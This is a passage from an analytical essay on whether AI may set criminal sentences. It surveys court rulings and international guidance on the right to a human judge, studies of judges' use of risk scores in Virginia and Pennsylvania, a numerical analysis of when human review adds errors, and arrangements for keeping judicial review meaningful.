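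The ruling is limited as a precedent because the judge had decided for himself, so the court never had to strike down a machine's decision. The court also gave a lot of weight to the order of events, and a judge who wanted to hide his reliance on a chatbot could easily write the judgment as if he had decided before consulting it.

Colombia's Supreme Court has since ruled similarly in a criminal case. El Cronista reports that the court found signs of generative AI in a lower court's analysis of the evidence. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own assessment of the evidence or draft decisions that imply conclusions about guilt. The court sent the case to another judge but left the earlier steps in the trial intact. One of the guarantees it said were at stake was the presumption of innocence, which protects people before conviction and so is less relevant to the burglar, who has admitted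 his guilt.

A 2022 opinion of China's Supreme People's Court similarly bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges. Judges may use AI output only as a reference and may stop using a tool at any time, and they remain ultimately responsible for their decisions. Lower courts are expected to follow the opinion, but it is a policy document, not a statute that gives defendants rights. Its main purpose is to ensure that someone is accountable for each judgment.

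Judges may also be less free to ignore the tool than they seem. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) cites research on Chinese courts which found that AI tools monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform. If a sentence turns out to be wrong, a judge has an excuse only if he followed the tool's recommendation. A rule that holds judges responsible for every decision could therefore push them to follow the tool.

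In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy in July 2025 for the state's district courts, which hear most criminal trials. Judges may not use AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment, and those who break the rules risk disciplinary action. This is stricter than the rule in Malaysia, where judges can see a recommended sentence before they decide. But like the Chinese opinion, it is a court's instruction to its own judges, and the same court could withdraw it.

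### International guidance

The most direct international statement of a right to a human judge is in a July 2025 report to the UN General Assembly by Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. She concludes that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". She urges states to uphold this right and doesn't limit it to serious cases. She points out that even a small claim can matter a great deal to someone who depends on the money.

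The right she interprets comes from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that most states have joined. Article 14 guarantees a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the committee that monitors the treaty regards this as a right without exceptions. Her interpretation isn't binding, because a special rapporteur is an independent expert who advises the UN, and neither Article 14 nor the committee's general comment on it requires the judge to be human.

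Satterthwaite supports her reading mainly with what judges told her. They agreed that AI must never replace a human in making the final decision. They said that family cases need human understanding, that AI can't reason and so can't give a reasoned decision, and that a criminal defendant's dignity is safe only if a human determines his guilt. Judges know a great deal about what their work requires, but they also have an obvious interest in concluding that nobody else can do it. The claim that AI can't reason is weaker than it used to be, and the dignity argument concerns guilt, so it would have to be extended to cover sentencing.

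Her report also quotes a 2025 ruling in which Pakistan's Supreme Court said the legitimacy of justice depends on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Most people may now believe this, but a belief's popularity isn't enough to justify a right.

One of her recommendations, that states never use predictive analytics as a basis for detention, goes further than most national law. *Loomis* also bars judges from using a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but her rule would cover bail as well. A state might then have to give up a tool that could keep some harmless people out of jail.

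In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines with 15 principles for the use of AI in courts. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes them as a benchmark for national and regional standards, and IFACCA's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) describes their aim as strengthening "human-led justice". The guidelines are not binding, but they can become law if national authorities adopt them. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court, with UNESCO's help, has adopted a policy that allows AI to support human decisions but not replace them.

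Other bodies have reached the same position. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI include the principle that people must always have effective access to a human judge. Canadian guidelines, described in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, direct judges never to delegate their decisions to AI. This agreement might influence the European Court or a national court when a case about automated sentencing arrives. It shouldn't count for too much, because the documents draw on each other, and courts and judges helped write many of them.

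Binding rules of this kind might still not ensure human decisions in practice. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI at work, while only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines. She also doubts that a judge can always check what a program has done. If a summary understates part of the evidence, the judge may disregard that part, and rereading everything to check the summary would take away any time saved.

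## What a human judge must do for the decision to count as human

Whether the burglar has had a human decision depends on what the judge did before she signed the order. A state could comply with many of these rules, at least on paper, by having a judge sign every sentence. But if a program returns 26 months and the judge signs without opening the file, the burglar has gained little except her signature.

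### Automation bias

The usual worry is automation bias. If the program omits the discount for the burglar's guilty plea and recommends 39 months, as in the earlier example, the judge might not notice because she assumes the discount has already been applied. Or she might think 39 months is too long but sign anyway because she trusts the program more than her own judgment.

There is little evidence so far that judges defer to risk scores in this way. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying the algorithm. The first randomised field trial, reported in 2023 and 2025, examined release before trial with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations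 70 per cent of the time, yet their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

These results may not carry over to automated sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review covers risk scores, which are numbers that a judge can easily set aside. A language model can recommend a sentence of 26 months and give fluent reasons for it, and the review doesn't show how judges respond to that kind of advice.

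Judges can also follow a score for reasons other than trust in it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about pretrial release hearings, which most often lasted about five minutes. The judges used scores selectively, citing them to justify harsh decisions that also helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who does this is using the score to defend a decision she made herself. Her written reasons would make the decision look more automated than it was, whereas a judge who copied the program's answer and then wrote her own reasons would make the decision look less automated than it was.

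### Virginia

The best evidence about sentencing itself comes from Virginia, which introduced a risk score for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. It covered drug, theft and fraud offences, so the burglar would not have had one. Lawmakers wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If an offender scored below a cut-off, officials ticked a box on his sentencing worksheet to recommend an alternative punishment, such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because the ordinary prison sentence still complied with the state's guidelines.

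Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the recommendation made a difference by comparing offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, except that only offenders below the cut-off received the recommendation. They were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases where it applied.

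Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction. Judges became more lenient with low-risk offenders and harsher with the rest, so total imprisonment hardly changed. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the score less.

The score added 13 points for being under 30 and only nine for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. Judges, however, continued the courts' tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. Offenders under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Young offenders' chance of being locked up rose by four percentage points relative to older ones, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the score.

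The score measured the risk of reoffending. Human judges added to this by considering how much blame a 20-year-old deserves, but their discretion also allowed them to treat people unfairly. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that black offenders received sentences about 12 per cent longer than other offenders, even after the analysis accounted for the risk score, the recommended sentence and which judge decided the case.

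Ignoring the score may also have been reasonable. Its accuracy was about 0.58 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much more information reached only 0.59, so the score's designers hadn't made an obvious mistake. Nonviolent offenders are fairly similar to each other, and their future crimes are hard to predict. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had followed the score strictly, there would have been less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for young offenders.

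How often judges follow a tool is a poor guide to its influence, because they would have made some of the same decisions without it. *Judging Risk* found that 42 per cent of Virginia's low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016, close to the earlier figure, although the score's influence had apparently declined since. It also found very wide differences between judges, most of whom complained that their areas lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge who agreed with the recommendation might therefore have had nowhere to send the offender.

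### Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's judges paid even less attention to their tool. In the early months of the pandemic, the state told its criminal courts to consult a new instrument that estimated whether an offender would be reconvicted within three years of release. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it. The state sentencing commission's early analysis found the tool had no effect.

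Distrust of algorithms was only a small part of the explanation. After years of criticism at public hearings, the commission had dropped its plan to show judges the scores. The final version only encouraged them to order a background report on low-risk and high-risk offenders. A report could take 60 days, and in many counties it contained little a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Most judges Pruss interviewed wanted more information at sentencing, such as which drug treatments work best.

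Interviews with 23 people can't show how common these views are, and judges may not want to admit that a computer influences them. Still, the evidence from the two states counts against assuming that judges will obey whatever program they are given.

The experience of Virginia and Pennsylvania is weaker evidence that judges would resist a program a state had brought in to save time. Virginia's judges could ignore the recommendation without consequence, and Pennsylvania's would have had to do extra work to follow theirs. A judge who could finish a case in two minutes by accepting a recommended 26 months, but had to write three pages to impose 24, would have an incentive to accept the recommendation.

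### When review makes sentences worse

Huq points out that human reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, so even a judge who takes the job seriously can leave more mistakes than she found. This weakens a common argument for human review, that a judge will catch the program's mistakes.

Suppose a system sentences 1,000 people and gets 100 of the sentences wrong. Only plain mistakes count here, such as a missing guilty-plea discount or a conviction that belongs to someone else, because people dispute which sentences are just. A reviewing judge corrects 30 of the errors and misses 70. She also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct sentences, perhaps because she misreads a file or thinks a discount doesn't apply when it does. After her review, 115 sentences are wrong.

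She has not been careless. She left 95 per cent of the sound sentences alone, and her 75 changes would look like proof that she was checking. The problem is that sound sentences outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, so a small error rate among them outweighs a much larger success rate among the others. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the share of sentences the system gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that the judge corrects, and w is the share of sound sentences that she spoils. In the example, c is 30 per cent and w is 5 per cent, so review helps only if the system gets more than about 14 per cent of sentences wrong. The same judge becomes more harmful as the system improves:

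| Errors by the system in 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Sound sentences she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

Counting errors treats them all alike, which can be unfair to the judge. If each of the 30 errors she corrected was 12 months and each of the 45 she introduced was two months, she removed 360 months of error and added 90. A state should therefore measure the size and direction of the errors as well as their number.

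If review makes sentences worse even by that measure, a state that keeps the judge must justify her role by the value of the process. It would be accepting some extra wrong sentences so that people have reasons they can contest, a public condemnation, or a judge who lives under the same law. That may be defensible, but only if the judge provides these things. A judge who signs without reading provides neither reasons nor condemnation, though she could in principle be punished under the law she applies.

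### What the judge has to do

For the burglar's 26-month sentence to be her own decision, a judge must know what he did, from the file and from hearing him or his lawyer. She must form a view of how serious it was and roughly what sentence it calls for, though she doesn't have to calculate the number herself. She must be free to reject the program's answer, with enough time to do so and no penalty for it. She must also accept the reasons she gives and be able to defend them on appeal.

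A judge may agree with the program every time and still be deciding, as long as she would overrule it if it were wrong. Taylor's Judge Joe also always agrees, but he would have agreed just as readily if the program had recommended 39 months. A court can test for this difference by adding invented files with known mistakes to the judges' caseload. A judge who accepts a sentence based on another man's conviction isn't reviewing the program's recommendation.

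Many sentences already fall short of this standard. Stevenson and Doleac report that most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and that prosecutors and defendants commonly agree on a specific sentence. The judge can then only approve the deal, or reject it and pass the case to another judge. A defender of AI sentencing can fairly ask why a judge may endorse a prosecutor's proposed sentence but not a program's. One answer is that two lawyers have at least argued about the particular defendant before reaching a plea deal. Anyone who finds that answer weak has reason to object to plea deals too.

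### Four ways to keep a human involved

States could protect human decisions by banning automated sentences, letting defendants opt out of them, allowing appeals to a judge, or making the judge record a provisional sentence before seeing the program's. The table shows how far each arrangement serves the four grounds for wanting a judge, assuming it works as intended.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Reasons | Condemnation | Reciprocity |
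|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated sentences | Only if judges err less than the program would | Yes, if the judge gives her own | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | Depends on how well defendants choose | From a judge for those who opt out, from the program for the rest | For the rest, only if public agents control the program | Only for those who opt out |
| Appeal to a human | Better, if the right people appeal | Yes, if the program's reasons are good enough to challenge | Without an appeal, only if public agents control the program | Only for those who get a fresh decision |
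| Provisional sentence first | Probably better | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on AI setting sentences is the simplest rule and the easiest to announce. Under a ban, courts lose the time the program would have saved and, if it is more accurate than judges, some accuracy as well. The ban fails if judges keep an advisory system and copy its answers. Vos (2025), speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked whether a law that reserved decisions for people should allow them "simply to endorse the AI's advice". He thought checking the advice in every case would be very expensive and might become impossible as machines improve.

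A simple calculation illustrates the pressure he describes. If sentencing takes a judge an hour and reviewing a recommendation takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases need 1,000 hours of her time without the program and about 167 with it. A finance ministry will see a saving of 833 hours, but the judge would have used those hours to read the files, listen to the lawyers and make up her mind.

An opt-out lets people who prefer the program use it, but the state has to keep enough judges for everyone who might ask for one, without knowing how many will. Over the years it may stop doing so, and then the wait will grow until hardly anyone asks. Victims also get no say in the choice.

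**An appeal to a human** lets the program deal with routine cases quickly. Vos suggested that people claiming damages for an injury might prefer an AI's figure now to a similar one from a judge in two years, especially if they could appeal to a judge. If the program awards too little in a civil claim like this, the court can order the rest later with interest, but nobody can give back months wrongly spent in prison. Vos called judges the last line of defence for individual liberty and concluded that an AI is probably not the independent tribunal that human rights law requires, though he could see both sides.

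One advantage of appeals over reviewing every case is that defendants can pick out the doubtful sentences for the judge. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 offenders appeal, and 60 of the system's 100 errors are among them. If the judge is as accurate as before, she corrects 18 of those errors and spoils seven of the 140 sound sentences. That leaves 89 errors, compared with 115 when she reviews every case. If the 200 appealed at random, only 20 of their sentences would be wrong, and she would leave 103 errors. So appeals work best when defendants can tell that something has gone wrong, which requires clear reasons and a competent lawyer. Appeals also mostly correct sentences that are too long, because few people appeal against one that is too short.

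A right to appeal to a human judge can also fail to provide a human decision. Vos points out that appeal courts don't overturn a decision just because they would have reached a different one. That makes sense when a judge has already used her discretion. But suppose any sentence from 24 to 28 months is reasonable for the burglar, the program chooses 26, and the appeal court upholds it because it is within that range. No human has decided how long he should serve. He needs a fresh hearing to get a human decision, and if most offenders ask for one, the state saves very little.

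The judge hears the case and **records a provisional sentence**, with her main reasons, before she opens the program's recommendation. She can then change her mind, but she has to explain why. Suppose she writes 39 months and the program recommends 26. She looks again, sees that she forgot the discount for the guilty plea, and corrects it. If the program instead recommends 32 because it gives more weight to the defendant's record, she may decide that her original sentence was right.

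The order matters because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. A judge who starts from 26 may adjust it only a little for the burglar in front of her, while one who starts from the file can notice information the program never received. The comparison can also make sentences more consistent. If each judge in the earlier example moved halfway from her own figure to the program's 24 months, the standard deviation of their sentences would fall from eight months to four.

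None of the studies above tested this arrangement, so its benefits are a prediction. Its main drawback is that it saves no time, since the judge does all of her present work and more. It could also become a formality. A busy judge might jot down a round number to get to the recommendation sooner, or learn to guess the program's figure. Lawyers might mention that figure at the hearing, before she has written anything. Researchers could use the record to detect this problem. If they found that judges moved all the way to the program's figure in 190 of 200 disagreements, they would have good reason to suspect that the provisional sentence had stopped mattering.

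For prison sentences, this last arrangement satisfies the most grounds for requiring a human decision, provided the state can afford it. A state that can't should at least offer a prompt, fresh hearing to anyone who asks, and devote its judges' limited time to cases involving long sentences or disputed facts.

### Waiver under pressure

An opt-out, like any right that a defendant can give up, protects people only if using it doesn't leave them much worse off. The shoplifter on remand expects a sentence of about four months. If waiting for a judge meant longer in jail, she would probably accept the program however much she wanted a judge. The burglar's choice is better evidence of what he prefers, because his time on remand counts toward his sentence and waiting doesn't keep him inside any longer.

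A state could make the shoplifter's choice more like his by treating the program's sentence as a limit on how long it may hold her while she waits for the judge. She would then leave after four months whichever she chose. Her lawyer would need to warn her that she might have to go back for two more months if the judge later gave her six. The state should also not offer a shorter sentence for accepting the program.

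Experience with trials suggests that these protections matter. In the early 2000s, juries decided about 2 per cent of Virginia's felony convictions and judges sitting alone decided about 10 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from guilty pleas. Many of those defendants were guilty and had no reason to want a trial, but the figures show how rare a procedure can become once people can trade it away. If 98 per cent of defendants accepted machine sentences, a government might say that the public had stopped caring about human judges, even if defendants had accepted only because the government made them wait too long for one.

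### Signs that review has become a formality

A low rate of disagreement with the program proves little by itself, because the program may usually be right. An inspector should look for more specific signs:

- Judges approve invented test files that contain obvious mistakes.
- They see the recommendation before they have read the file or heard the defendant.
- The time they spend on a case is too short to read it.
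- They must explain themselves when they depart from the program but not when they follow it.
- Their reasons repeat the program's wording, or would fit any other burglar equally well.
- Departures count against them when they seek promotion or reappointment.
- Appeal courts defer to sentences that no human being chose.
- Defendants who ask for a judge spend longer in custody than those who don't.
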